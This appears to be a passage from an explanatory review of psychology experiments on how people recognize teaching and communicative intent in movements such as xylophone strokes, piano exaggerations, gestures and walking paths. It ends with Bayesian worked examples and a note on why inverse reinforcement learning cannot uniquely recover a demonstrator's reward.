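| Choice offered | Higher strokes | Slower overall | Longer rise or fall, relative to the whole stroke |
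|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or coordinating | Coordinating | Coordinating, if the slowdown was large | Coordinating |
| Alone or teaching | Teaching | Teaching | Little effect |
| Coordinating or teaching | Coordinating, but weakly | No detectable effect | Coordinating |

In the last row, a longer fall had this effect in both experiments that tested it, but a longer rise had this effect only when the overall speed was constant.

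McEllin generated all the sequences, though he told observers that half came from each of the two situations. No answer was right or wrong, so the observers' accuracy can't be measured or compared with chance. When he and his colleagues write that people could "discriminate" teaching from playing alone, they mean that people's answers depended systematically on the movements. McEllin leaves the question of whether observers can recognize a real teacher to future work.

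High strokes made people more likely to answer "teaching" when the alternative was playing alone, and less likely when the alternative was coordinating. The two results are compatible because a forced choice measures only how well teaching explains a movement compared with the alternative offered.

The observers' expectations only partly matched how the players had moved. They were right to associate a slow fall with coordination. But they took slow playing as a sign of teaching, although the demonstrators had not reliably slowed down. They also took high strokes to suggest coordination rather than teaching, although stroke height had not detectably differed between the two groups of players. McEllin suggests that people may have more experience of exaggerating their movements to coordinate than to teach.

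Exaggerating a movement more doesn't always make it look more like teaching. When the playing was slow, the sequences with the longest falls got fewer "teaching" answers. McEllin thinks people may have taken the long falls for hesitation or bad playing.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Observers in the first experiments were slightly biased towards answering "coordinating" and "teaching," even though McEllin had told them to expect solo performances just as often. He suggests that people tend to see social relations even when cues are minimal. This bias would affect judgments of high and low strokes alike, so it can't explain the difference between those judgments.

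When an experiment uses real performances, researchers can measure this lean separately from the ability to tell them apart. They need two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of teaching performances that an observer calls teaching, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other performances that she also calls teaching. The standard measures of sensitivity and bias are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

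The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If an observer says "teaching" equally often for both kinds of performance, d′ is 0 however often she says it. A negative c means she favors the answer "teaching".

Suppose one observer calls 70 percent of teaching performances teaching, but also 65 percent of the others. A second observer calls 52.5 percent of teaching performances teaching, and 47.5 percent of the others. With equal numbers of each kind, both observers are right 52.5 percent of the time, and both have a d′ of about 0.13 or 0.14. The first is strongly biased towards "teaching" (c is about −0.45), while the second is unbiased. Neither is good at the task. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 would be right 69 percent of the time.

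An observer with no sensitivity will average 50 percent on a balanced set, whatever her bias. Accuracy reliably above 50 percent on such a set is therefore evidence that people can hear or see some difference. On an unbalanced set it might not be, because if only one performance in ten is teaching, someone who never answers "teaching" is right 90 percent of the time.

### Pianists exaggerate what they are teaching

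A xylophone player who lifts the mallet unusually high stands out because ordinary players have no reason to. Pianists vary the loudness, smoothness and timing of their notes even when they aren't teaching, so exaggeration is harder to recognize. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) asked whether pianists still play differently when they teach.

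They had 31 pianists play a simple piece based on scales as if for an audience and as if for students who already knew the notes and were learning the expression. Each pianist played it eight times each way. One version of the score had changes in articulation, between smooth, connected notes (legato) and short, separate ones (staccato). The other had changes in dynamics, between loud (forte) and soft (piano). In a second experiment, 20 more highly trained pianists played an adapted passage from a sonatina by Clementi.

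When the pianists taught articulation, their staccato notes became more separate. In the first experiment, the average gap between them grew from 128 to 134 milliseconds. Legato didn't detectably change, perhaps because the notes were already about as connected as they could be at that tempo. When the pianists taught dynamics, they made bigger jumps in loudness where the score changed between loud and soft. On the piano's 128-step scale for how fast a key is struck, the average jump from soft to loud grew from 21 to 24 in the first experiment and from 16 to 21 in the second. Tominaga and colleagues found these bigger jumps while exploring the data from the first experiment, then predicted them for the second and found them again.

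The pianists didn't reliably exaggerate dynamics when teaching articulation, or articulation when teaching dynamics. They played slightly more slowly when teaching articulation but not when teaching dynamics. If they had been making everything more dramatic, or playing more carefully because they were thinking about students, the changes would probably have been less selective. This selectivity makes the exaggeration better evidence of teaching, at least for a listener who knows what the lesson is about.

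The students were imaginary, however, and about half of the pianists had never taught. Real teachers can also respond to what a learner does. *The Sound of Teaching Music* (Tominaga, 2023) reports a later study in which pianists heard recordings made to sound like novices and then played as if teaching. They emphasized articulation more when the novice had left it out. It also describes a study by Fukuyama and colleagues (2015) in which caregivers showed infants how to stack nesting cups. The caregivers stopped exaggerating once the infant succeeded or when the infant clearly lacked the motor skill.

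The teacher in Ho and colleagues' model also stops teaching once her observer has nothing left to learn. If someone exaggerates her movements after a learner's mistake and stops after the learner gets it right, she is probably teaching, since a person who always moved that way would have no reason to stop.

### Can musicians hear the difference?

Tominaga then played these recordings to twenty other musicians with at least six years of training. Each heard 96 recordings of the simple piece, half from the teaching condition and half from the performing condition, with the score in front of them. After each recording, they answered yes or no to whether the pianist had played it for teaching.

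They were right 52.7 percent of the time, which was significantly better than chance but amounts to between two and three more correct answers out of 96 than guessing would give. They did better on dynamics (55.2 percent) than on articulation (50.2 percent, no better than chance). Twenty other musicians heard 72 recordings of the sonatina and were right 52.8 percent of the time. Their accuracy was not significantly above chance for either technique on its own.

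An unbiased listener with this accuracy provides almost no evidence about a single recording. If teaching and performing are equally likely beforehand, her answer of "teaching" raises the probability of teaching to about 0.53. By comparison, one clear approach to a goal in Ho and colleagues' grid raised it to 0.63.

All the listeners in an experiment heard the same recordings, and the significance test treats only the listeners as a sample. The test therefore doesn't show that musicians would beat chance on a new set of recordings. The second experiment, with a different piece and different pianists, makes this more likely.

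The listeners were rarely much better than guessing, but they largely agreed on what teaching sounds like. For the recordings of articulation in the simple piece, tempo and features such as how connected the notes were explained about 65 percent of the variation in how often listeners judged a recording to be teaching. Tempo had the strongest influence, with a correlation of 0.77 between slowness and "teaching" answers. Yet the pianists hardly slowed down to teach articulation, typically leaving about 190 milliseconds between notes, compared with 185 when they performed it. The listeners relied mainly on a cue that separated the recordings poorly, which would help explain why they agreed with each other but were right only half the time.

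They made a similar mistake with dynamics. They again answered "teaching" more often for slower recordings of the simple piece, although the pianists' typical tempo had been the same in both conditions. McEllin's observers had also expected teachers to be slow. That expectation may be reasonable in everyday life, since people often slow down to show something to a beginner, but these pianists had heard a metronome before each performance, which may have discouraged them from slowing down.

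Contrast in loudness was a better cue. For both pieces, listeners more often labeled a recording "teaching" when it had bigger jumps between loud and soft, and the pianists had made bigger jumps when teaching. For the sonatina, listeners relied on loudness more consistently than on any other cue. They no longer treated exaggerated staccato or legato as a sign of teaching, perhaps because they could attribute it to the pianist's interpretation.

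In *What makes musicians infer teaching intentions?* (2022), a preprint on these experiments, Tominaga and her colleagues conclude that simpler music may make some teaching intentions easier to recognize. Listeners used more cues with the simple piece, but their overall accuracy was practically the same for both pieces.

### Knowing how someone usually plays

Part of the difficulty is that no listener could have recognized the teaching in some of the recordings. Tominaga chose the recordings at random from all the usable ones, and she notes that some have none of the typical features of teaching, possibly because the pianist found it hard to imagine a student.

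The published averages allow a rough estimate of how well anyone could have done. A listener who judged each recording only by the jump from soft to loud, using the best possible cutoff, would be right about 57 percent of the time for the simple piece and 61 percent for the sonatina. The musicians scored 55 and 53 percent on these recordings, so for the simple piece they were close to the best score possible with this cue. A listener who used only staccato could score at most about 55 percent on the simple piece.

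The listener would do much better if she could compare two versions by the same pianist. Pianists differ so much in how strongly they contrast loud and soft that the differences hide the small change each makes when teaching. If the listener heard both of a pianist's versions and picked the one with more contrast, she would be right about 82 percent of the time for the simple piece and 75 percent for the sonatina.

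These estimates assume bell-shaped scores and use each pianist's average over several performances, which varies less than a single performance. A listener could also combine several cues. Still, the gap between 57 and 82 percent suggests that knowing the demonstrator helps the observer a great deal. A pupil who has heard her teacher in concert may notice that the teacher is exaggerating, while a stranger might think the teacher always plays like that.

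An observer could also watch whether a person's movements change when the audience changes. McEllin describes a study by Vesper and Richardson (2014) in which one person led another in tapping a sequence of targets. Leaders raised their hands higher when the follower could see the whole movement than when he could see only its start and end. A person who simply liked large movements would make them in both cases.

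### Noticing without being asked

People can recognize some intentions from movement more easily. Both McEllin and Tominaga cite Cavallo and colleagues (2016), who showed people someone reaching for a bottle either to drink or to pour from it. Wrist height and hand opening predicted how well observers could tell the two apart. Accuracy changed when the researchers altered these features, which is good evidence that observers were using them.

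People can't always read intentions this way outside such controlled displays. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) found that adults did not distinguish two ordinary action intentions in naturalistic scenes. In McEllin's experiments, people judging whether someone was playing alone or coordinating ignored duration when height also varied, but used it when height stayed constant and the changes in duration were larger. This suggests that richer scenes might make the task harder because a subtle cue that people can use on its own may have little influence when something more obvious is also changing.

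All these experiments also helped observers a great deal by naming the possible intentions. McEllin's observers knew that they would see two kinds of playing, and only the height and timing of the dot's movements varied systematically. Cooperative observers would naturally connect those differences with the two answers. They still had to decide that high strokes meant teaching and low ones meant playing alone, and they mostly agreed, so they evidently had expectations about how teachers move. But this doesn't show that they would have thought of teaching if nobody had mentioned it.

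In the terms of the lawn example, the experimenter had told participants that the prior probability of teaching was one half and that there was only one other possible explanation. Someone who happens to see a stranger playing the xylophone has no such guidance. If teaching is rare, a slightly high stroke should do little to convince her that the player is teaching. She could also explain the stroke by the player's habits, nerves or wish to impress. To find out whether people notice teaching unprompted, researchers could show them a single performance and ask an open question about what the player was doing.

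McEllin also cautions that his observers may have recognized that a movement was suited to informing someone without recognizing that the player openly wanted to communicate. This is Wilson and Sperber's distinction between informative and communicative intentions. He thinks people may explicitly notice a communicative intention only when a movement is very inefficient, as when a player waves the mallet to get attention.

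Like the standard algorithm that learned from the grid paths, an infant may benefit from exaggeration without recognizing it as teaching. When adults demonstrate toys to infants, they use larger, more repetitive movements than they do with other adults, and infants look at these demonstrations, called "motionese", for longer. Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), whose work McEllin describes, applied a simple model of visual attention to these movements. The model responds only to how much things stand out and does not represent intentions, yet with motionese it still selected the important parts of the action. So an infant who watches closely may be responding to the size of the movement rather than to the adult's wish to teach.

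Even a learner who knows she is being taught can misread a demonstration. A piano teacher Tominaga interviewed said she sometimes exaggerates to make a point in a lesson, and that her students come back the following week overdoing it and adding accents she hadn't asked for. She then gets them to tone it down. The students knew she was teaching, but they took the exaggeration for part of how the piece should sound.

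## Unfamiliar gestures: deciding whether a movement is meant to communicate

A pianist who exaggerates her staccato is still playing the piece, which is partly why listeners struggle to tell that she is teaching. Other movements make little sense unless they are messages. *Movement as a message* (Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, 2018) gives the example of someone raising her arm with her open palm facing inwards, which means "thank you" in some cultures. A visitor who has never seen this will probably suspect that it is a gesture, even if he doesn't know what it means.

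Eye contact and familiarity with local gestures often help an observer to recognize a gesture. But children use gestures effectively before they are two, and every gesture is new to them at some point. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (2022), Royka, Chen and colleagues propose that observers also reason about what purpose the movement could serve.

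### Ruling out physical goals

People usually move to achieve a physical goal, such as picking up a cup or reaching a door. Royka and colleagues hypothesize that observers expect a communicator to choose a movement that quickly reveals that she has no such goal. They call a movement "rare" if people hardly ever make it while pursuing a physical goal. A thumbs-up is rare in this sense, however often people give one. Inefficient movements are not always rare, because people also make mistakes and walk around obstacles while pursuing physical goals. One easy way to make a movement rare is to repeat it without changing anything.

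Their model is a relative of the calculation for the lawn. Let a be the movements that the observer sees, W the possibility that the person is acting on the physical world, and g one particular goal she might have there:

P(W | a) ∝ P(W) × Σ P(a | g) P(g | W)

The sum runs over every physical goal in the scene. It stays high if even one of them would explain the movement well, so it is small only when the movement is a poor way of achieving any of those goals.

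To turn this into a probability, the observer also needs to know how a communicator would move. *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection* (Royka, Heuser and Schouwstra, 2024) makes the simplest assumption, that a communicator is equally likely to make any move.

Suppose a woman is in a corridor with something useful at each end. If she wants one of them, she steps towards it 90 percent of the time and away from it 10 percent of the time. If she is communicating, she is equally likely to step either way. The observer starts with even odds that she is communicating. He learns nothing from her first step, since there is something useful in either direction. If her second step goes the same way, the probability that she is communicating drops to 0.38. If she steps back instead, it rises to 0.74, and if she then goes out and back again, to 0.89. Now suppose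 that only one end has anything useful. A single step towards the empty end raises the probability to 0.83, so she has less need to repeat herself.

### Moving dots and lakes

Royka and colleagues first tested the idea in the three experiments of *Movement as a message*. The 2022 paper reports these again, along with a replication of each. Every sample had 30 people. Participants watched a dot that represented an anthropologist walking around a remote island. On some days she went about her work, and on others she walked in agreed patterns to send a message to a helicopter overhead. The researchers told participants that she was communicating in about half of the videos and asked them to rate each one from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating).

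The first experiment had 23 paths and a simple measure of rarity:

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end) / (distance walked)

A straight walk scores 0, a 40-meter walk that ends 10 meters from its starting point scores 0.75, and a walk that returns to its starting point scores 1. People rated rarer paths as more communicative, with a correlation between rarity and average rating of 0.80, and 0.87 in the replication.

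A second experiment varied repetition while keeping the total distance the same. The dot followed a short path once, followed it and retraced it, or did that twice. Each repetition added about 1.4 points to the rating. The first repetition also returned the dot to its starting point, which raised its rarity score to 1, so that increase can't be attributed to repetition alone. The second repetition did not change the score, but ratings still rose. In the first experiment, among paths that ended where they started, people also rated retraced paths higher than loops.

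Royka and colleagues tested whether paths look like messages simply because they are complicated. They showed 12 paths twice, once on open ground and once with lakes closely bordering the route on both sides, which gave the anthropologist a practical reason to walk that way. The average rating was 4.64 on open ground and 2.99 between the lakes, and the replication gave almost the same result (4.92 and 3.06). The dot moved identically in both versions, so people must have been considering why she would take that path. Royka and colleagues mention that some people use this kind of inference to hide an insult, for example by scratching an eye with the middle finger so they can claim it was only an itch.

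People might also have answered "communicating" only because they couldn't think of anything else. To check this, Royka and colleagues showed the 23 paths to new participants without mentioning messages, and asked them to suggest what the anthropologist was doing and rate how hard it was to think of an explanation. The correlation between rarity and difficulty was 0.10, and 0.38 in the replication. The paper treats neither correlation as reliable, although it counts an effect as reliable if its confidence interval excludes chance, and the interval for the 0.38 ran from 0.14 to 0.83. Rare paths may well have been somewhat harder to explain, but this relation is still much weaker than the one between rarity and looking communicative.

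The full model, which sums over all the places the anthropologist might be heading for, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.77, no better than the simple measure of distance. Royka and colleagues think this is because the model uses only the completed path, whereas people also care how early the path stops making practical sense. People found retraced paths more communicative than the model predicted, and found paths that wandered towards one part of the island, which look like ordinary walking at first, less communicative. Without these two groups, which made up 6 of the 23 paths, the correlation rose to 0.90. However, the researchers singled out these groups because the model did worst on them, so some improvement was to be expected. Testing a model that includes this timing on new paths would be more convincing.

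### Hand movements

For the other four studies, Royka and colleagues filmed a woman who stops stirring a bowl, makes a hand movement and goes back to stirring. Her eyes are never visible. In the ordinary version, the movement has an obvious use, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In the rare version, she makes a similar movement in a place where it accomplishes nothing. In two further versions, she repeats the ordinary or the rare movement three times.

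American participants read that the woman came from a remote island, so they shouldn't expect to know her gestures. In two sets of videos with different actors, rarity added about 1.6 points to the seven-point rating of how likely she was to be communicating. Repetition added 0.8 points in one set and 1.3 in the other. Rarity and repetition had much weaker effects when other people rated how weird the movements were, so oddness alone doesn't explain the result. The rare movements also didn't resemble gestures that people already knew, since participants who heard that every movement was a gesture rated all four versions about equally unfamiliar.

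The researchers then showed the videos to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and to people in San Borja, the nearest market town. In each trial, participants saw an ordinary movement next to a rare or repeated version and chose the one in which they thought the woman was communicating. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Group | Chose the rare version | Chose the repeated version |
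|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |
| San Borja residents | 61% | 76% |
| US students | 84% | 91% |

A second set of videos gave nearly the same result with the Tsimane' (58 and 61 percent). All these figures are reliably above chance, but a preference of 56 percent is slight. Royka and colleagues suggest that the tendency may be universal and that people who are used to experiments show it more strongly. They also warn that the groups may have understood the task differently, in which case the percentages can't be compared.

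The next study asked participants whether the woman was alone in the room, not whether she was communicating. When they saw a rare, repeated movement, 79 percent of the Tsimane' answers and 95 percent of the American ones were that someone else was there. For ordinary movements, the figures were 32 and 25 percent. These results exclude 26 Tsimane' participants, nearly a third of those tested, who gave the same answer every time.

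The last study came close to asking the open question that nobody had asked the people watching McEllin's xylophone players. Participants simply explained what the woman was doing. When the movements were rare and repeated, 81 percent of the explanations from Americans and 62 percent of those from the Tsimane' mentioned a message, counting only explanations that mentioned either a physical goal or a message. For ordinary movements, the figures were only 7 and 16 percent. So people do think of communication without a list of options. They had a hint, though, since one of the two practice videos showed someone pointing, and the researchers explained what she was doing. More than a third of the American answers fit neither category, often because they only described the movement.

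As with the xylophone sequences, there was no right answer, because the actors made every version on request. The studies therefore measure what people expect a message to look like. They also leave out eye gaze, which may be the cue observers use most. In *Communicative intent modulates production and perception of actions and gestures* (2018), Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues found that people detected communicative intent mainly from gaze, and used the movement itself only when they couldn't see the eyes.

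### How people make a signal recognizable

Observers have good reason to expect rare and repeated movements only if communicators actually make them. In *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues had online players move a robot's arm over buttons to fly a spaceship. Occasionally an alien alert sounded, and the player had to warn a partner who could see the arm but not the buttons. The partner was imaginary, so players got no feedback on whether their signals worked.

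In one version, all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, and the partner supposedly knew this. Players made 69 percent of their signals entirely in the empty bottom half. In the other version, buttons covered the whole screen, so every location had a practical use. Players made almost ten more back-and-forth movements in the ten-second intervals with an alert than in those without one.

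This is what the corridor example would suggest, except that players did more than seemed necessary when they had an empty half to move into. Going there should have been a clear signal by itself, but in 85 percent of their signals there, they also waved the arm repeatedly. They may have wanted to make sure they were understood, like the teachers who looped back and forth over the colored tiles.

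Established gestures follow the same pattern. For the 2024 study, Royka and colleagues collected 271 conventional gestures from 30 countries. Five people rated, from 0 to 10, how uncommon each movement would be if it weren't a gesture. The average rating was above 5 for 259 of them, and about half of those involved repetition. Several of the exceptions are useful because they are easy to miss, such as scratching under one's eye to warn somebody that a person nearby is stealing.

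This does not mean that nearly every rare movement is a gesture. To estimate how many are, an observer would need to know how often people make equally odd movements for other reasons, and *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection* has no comparison set of everyday movements.

### The mug on the table

*Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that someone who mimes drinking looks less communicative when there is nothing around to drink from than when there is something. We would expect the opposite if a movement looked communicative because it achieves nothing.

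Gong and colleagues begin with a driver who takes a phone call while music is playing and turns an imaginary knob in the air. Her passenger turns down the volume, which he can do only because he recognizes the action she is miming. Gong and colleagues contrast two theories of how observers recognize such a mime. On the "parallel theory", under which they place the work of Royka and colleagues, a practical explanation competes with a communicative one, so an observer who finds the practical explanation less likely should find the communicative one more likely. On the "envelope theory", the message contains the practical action, as the driver's message contains the turning of a knob, so an observer who can't identify the action is less likely to see a message.

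To compare the theories, Gong and colleagues filmed an actress making 30 movements, each in three settings. The object that belonged to the movement, such as a mug for drinking, was either in her hand, on the table within reach but untouched, or absent. The movement was the same in all three settings. Thirty students each watched 30 one-second videos, one of each movement and ten in each setting. They rated how communicative each video was, from 1 to 7, and then wrote what the woman was doing.

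| Setting | Average rating | Viewers who named the intended action |
|---|---|---|
| Object in hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Object on the table, untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| No object | 3.87 | 42% |

Ratings peaked in the middle row, whereas the parallel theory predicts that they will rise from the top row to the bottom. Miming at an empty table scored slightly lower than actually using the object. In both mimed settings, movements that more viewers could identify received higher ratings.

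So a lack of practical purpose isn't enough to make a movement look like a message, at least when it is a mime. The two explanations may still compete. When the woman raises an empty hand to her mouth while her mug stands on the table, a viewer can rule out that she is drinking, and "she is telling me something about drinking" explains the scene well. Without a mug, he can still rule out drinking, but he may never think of it, and then the communicative explanation accounts for the movement little better than fidgeting or stretching. The assumption that a communicator is equally likely to make any movement is wrong. People who mime choose movements that others can identify, and an observer who expects this would rate the middle setting highest while still weighing one explanation against the other.

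Gong and colleagues deliberately let the students decide what "communicative" meant. Some may have rated how clearly the video conveyed an action, which would by itself link recognition to the ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because real use of the object conveyed the action most clearly but was rated a point less communicative than miming the action beside the object.

Participants in the two sets of experiments also judged different kinds of movement. Royka and colleagues had told theirs to expect the established gestures of strangers, so being unable to identify a movement was no reason to think it wasn't a gesture. According to the 2022 paper, improvised gestures are harder to get right because they must resemble a practical action enough to convey their meaning while making clear that they aren't one. One solution it mentions is to reach for an object but stop before touching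 it, which is much like Gong and colleagues' middle setting.

### Signals that waste no effort

Some signals involve no unusual movement. *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) describes an office where one hallway leads only to the copy room and another leads to both the copy room and the break room. An employee who wants her boss to know that she is going to make copies can show this by taking the first hallway, which requires no extra steps if both routes are the same length.

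Royka and colleagues tested this on grids with three pieces of fruit, in a more varied version of Ho and colleagues' three-goal game. Eighty people each played eight rounds. Some only had to reach a particular fruit, while others also had to help a later observer guess the fruit as early as possible. Although nobody told them to keep their routes short, 604 of the 640 paths were as short as they could be, and the two groups didn't detectably differ in how many extra moves they made. The few detours in the second group looked like mistakes.

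But the signalers chose different short paths. Royka and colleagues modeled an observer who, after every move, updates his beliefs about which of the three fruits is the goal. Early in the path, the model gave the correct fruit a probability about 0.16 higher when the player was signaling. The gap narrowed with each step, since the goal of any path eventually becomes clear.

Another 41 people watched 24 of these paths, all as short as possible, and rated whether each player had been signaling or just collecting fruit. Unlike the hand movements, these paths came with a record of how players had actually used them. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with the share of players on each path who had been signaling. People can therefore detect some signals that contain no wasted movement. But Royka and colleagues had told the raters that some players were signaling, and leave open whether anyone would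 notice this unprompted.

A single choice would be weak evidence that someone is signaling. Suppose an employee who isn't trying to signal takes each of two hallways half the time, and one who wants to reassure her boss always takes the one that makes her goal obvious. If the boss sees an employee make five such obvious choices in different parts of the building, the probability that she is signaling rises from 1/2 to 0.97. Royka and colleagues propose that future work test whether people begin to suspect a signal when someone repeatedly makes her goals obvious.

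The employee may also prefer that her boss doesn't notice. Royka and colleagues distinguish signaling from communicating, which also requires the observer to recognize that the actor meant to inform him. Wilson and Sperber's guest communicates in this sense when she waves her empty glass. Royka and colleagues' example of signaling is a person walking quickly behind a stranger at night, who crosses the street early so that the stranger won't feel followed. The signal works even if the stranger never realizes it was one. They suggest that wasted movement may matter more when the observer has to recognize the intention, since an efficient path gives him little reason to look for one.

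### When a message is also a useful action

None of these studies tested whether people can recognize teaching, which is only one kind of communication. Someone who waves hello or warns a partner about aliens is communicating but isn't showing anyone how to do something, so an observer who took every rare, repeated movement for teaching would mistake some other kinds of communication for it.

He would also miss many real lessons, because a demonstration usually does have a physical goal. Royka and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their studies treated physical and communicative goals as alternatives, although one action can serve both. A woman may move a hammer up and down both to drive in a nail and to show an apprentice how to do it. Driving in the nail completely explains her movements, just as the lakes explained the anthropologist's. The experiment with mimes doesn't fill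 this gap. Ratings were close to the middle of the scale when the actress really used the object, but Gong and colleagues didn't compare using it for a learner with using it alone.

Rarity could still help an observer judge part of an action, such as the loops on the colored tiles, which the player's physical goal doesn't explain. The player might be making the loops to teach someone, or might just enjoy the movement, as a dancer does.

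## A demonstrator who takes a detour: teaching or liking the route

Suppose a woman is crossing a board of colored tiles to reach a goal. She steps on an orange tile, turns back to step on it again, and then walks on. She may be showing someone that orange is safe, or she may enjoy stepping on it. In the tile game that Ho and colleagues designed, loops like this were common among people who were teaching and very rare among everyone else, but the players had no particular reason to like a color.

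In an invented example, an observer weighs the two explanations for a demonstrator's detour. Before she sets out, he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she is teaching and, independently, a 0.1 chance that she likes the tile.

| The woman | Probability beforehand | Chance that she loops | Probability after a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, indifferent to the tile | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Literal, likes the tile | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
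| Teaching, indifferent to the tile | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Teaching, likes the tile | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

After the loop, the probability that she is teaching is 0.75 and the probability that she likes the tile is 0.30. Both have risen because either would explain what she did, but evidence for one now lowers the probability of the other. If the observer learns for certain that she was teaching, the probability that she likes the tile falls back to 0.12. If he learns that nobody could have been watching, so that she had no one to teach, it rises to 0.85. An observer who assumes that people are never teaching will arrive at 0.85 even when she is surrounded by beginners.

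Someone who only wants to know where he can step may not need to decide whether she was teaching or likes the route, since orange is probably safe either way. A robot that will later plan her routes does need to decide, because if she was teaching, sending her over the orange tile again would only waste her time.

### Seeing the movement as the goal

The prior of 0.1 is made up, but there is evidence about when people think of this explanation. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed American adults an animated character called Tim, who jumped and slid to the left and right in a regular pattern. For 26 viewers, the scene contained colored balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls, and all of them said he intended to do that. Another 102 viewers saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said he simply intended to make those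 movements. About a third still said he had a goal beyond the movements, such as reaching for something above him.

People might describe the movements only because they have no better answer. To check this, Schachner and Carey asked viewers in a second experiment what Tim was keeping secret. Most said that they didn't know or that he had no secret, and nobody said the movements were his secret. Viewers' predictions about what Tim would do next also fitted their answers about his intention. In the first experiment, 84 percent of viewers who said the movement was the goal expected the pattern to continue, compared with 58 percent of those who named an outside goal.

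Their third experiment most resembles the detour. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only moved towards the box, none of 30 viewers thought jumping was his aim. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 did. With more trips back and forth, the share stayed between 33 and 43 percent. Royka and colleagues, by contrast, found that a path looked more like a message each time the walker repeated it. Repetition may therefore suggest communication more than enjoyment, although the two teams used different videos and asked different questions.

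A few viewers imagined an audience unprompted, thinking that Tim was displaying his star or trying to get people to notice it. Schachner and Carey counted these answers as outside goals. They put entertaining oneself and entertaining others in a single category, so their figures can't show how often people prefer explanations involving an audience to ones involving enjoyment.

People seem to explain a movement by enjoyment when they can't explain it by a practical goal. Schachner and Carey point out that a Bayesian observer would do the same. People could want to make any movement, so "she wanted to move like that" fits all of them without predicting a particular one, and each specific wish gets only a tiny share of the prior. Suppose the 0.1 in the table is the chance that the woman likes one of five colors. The chance that she likes orange is then 0.02, and her loop raises it only to 0.07.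 We would also have to divide the prior for teaching if there were several things she might want to teach.

The idea that people value what they work for appears in infancy. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but had to do more to reach one of them. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal that had taken more effort. By the same reasoning, the woman's extra steps suggest that she values the orange tile. That is a good inference if she is simply acting, but it goes wrong if she took the extra steps for her observer's benefit.

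She may also be following a custom, which the table leaves out. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed 15-month-olds a character who copied the paths of two others, one of whom took a needlessly long way round. The infants looked longer when the copier then approached the efficient character, which suggests that they had expected it to prefer the inefficient one. When the character had only watched the other two, the infants expected the opposite. There were only 16 infants in each group, but the pattern makes sense. Two people who make the same strange loop have probably influenced each other or learned it from the same source, whereas strangers can easily take the same shortest path. If the woman's whole family loops over orange tiles, she may be doing what her family does rather than teaching the route or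 enjoying it.

### Efficient by her own standards

In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020) propose that observers compare a person's movements with how that person usually moves, rather than with the most efficient movement possible. In one experiment, people quickly learned a character's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when inferring the character's goal. In another, people explained the movements in their own words, and whether they attributed a goal to a superfluous movement depended on how efficient it was for that character, not on how efficient the path was in itself.

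In the table, the 0.01 chance that she loops for no reason represents her usual way of moving. Suppose the observer knows that she is absent-minded and loops for no reason on a fifth of her walks. If the other chances stay the same, a loop now raises the probability of teaching only to 0.43 and the probability of liking to 0.18. For stronger evidence, he would need to see her do something unusual for her, much as a listener who knows how a pianist normally plays can more easily notice when she exaggerates.

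But an observer who discounts a person's habits can miss a preference. A woman who loves orange tiles will loop over them regularly, and an observer who attributes this to her odd way of walking won't count it as evidence that she likes them. He can avoid this by learning how she moves on boards that have no orange tiles.

### A reward that fits any behavior

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how often each kind of woman loops. If he also has to infer this from her behavior, he may never be able to tell why she loops.

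A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state s, which here means each position on the board. Take any policy that gives every action some chance and depends only on the state. Then calculate:

Q(s, a) = τ log π(a | s)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A literal demonstrator with reward r and temperature τ follows exactly this policy. Moving the last term of the second line to the other side shows that Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards, which is how the literal model defines it. Only one Q satisfies this equation for a given r, so this Q is the demonstrator's. Boltzmann choice makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), and exp(Q/τ) equals π(a | s) by the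 first line.

Skalse and Abate (2022) note in a footnote to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if someone takes every action with nonzero probability, those probabilities always match noisy choice under some set of Q values, and some reward always produces those Q values.

Suppose the goal is worth 10 points to her and a loop lowers that to 9 by delaying it (γ = 0.9). At a temperature of 0.22, a literal woman who is indifferent to the loop takes it about 1 percent of the time, as in the table, and one who gets 1 point of enjoyment from each loop takes it half the time. If a teacher goes back 40 percent of the time when she is next to the tile, a literal woman who gets 0.91 points of enjoyment from each loop would behave in exactly the same way. An observer who sees only their moves can't tell the two women apart, however long he watches.

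The formula initially gives −0.10 points for a loop and −0.11 for reaching the goal, so she oddly appears to dislike both. Adding 10.11 to both Q values changes the rewards to 0.91 and 10 without changing her behavior, which depends only on the difference between the Q values.

So even an observer who is certain that she is literal can't fully recover her reward. The same is true in a closely related model of noisy choice, in which people are rewarded for varying their behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity as a property of the model that no estimation method can remove. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for much more general kinds of states and actions.

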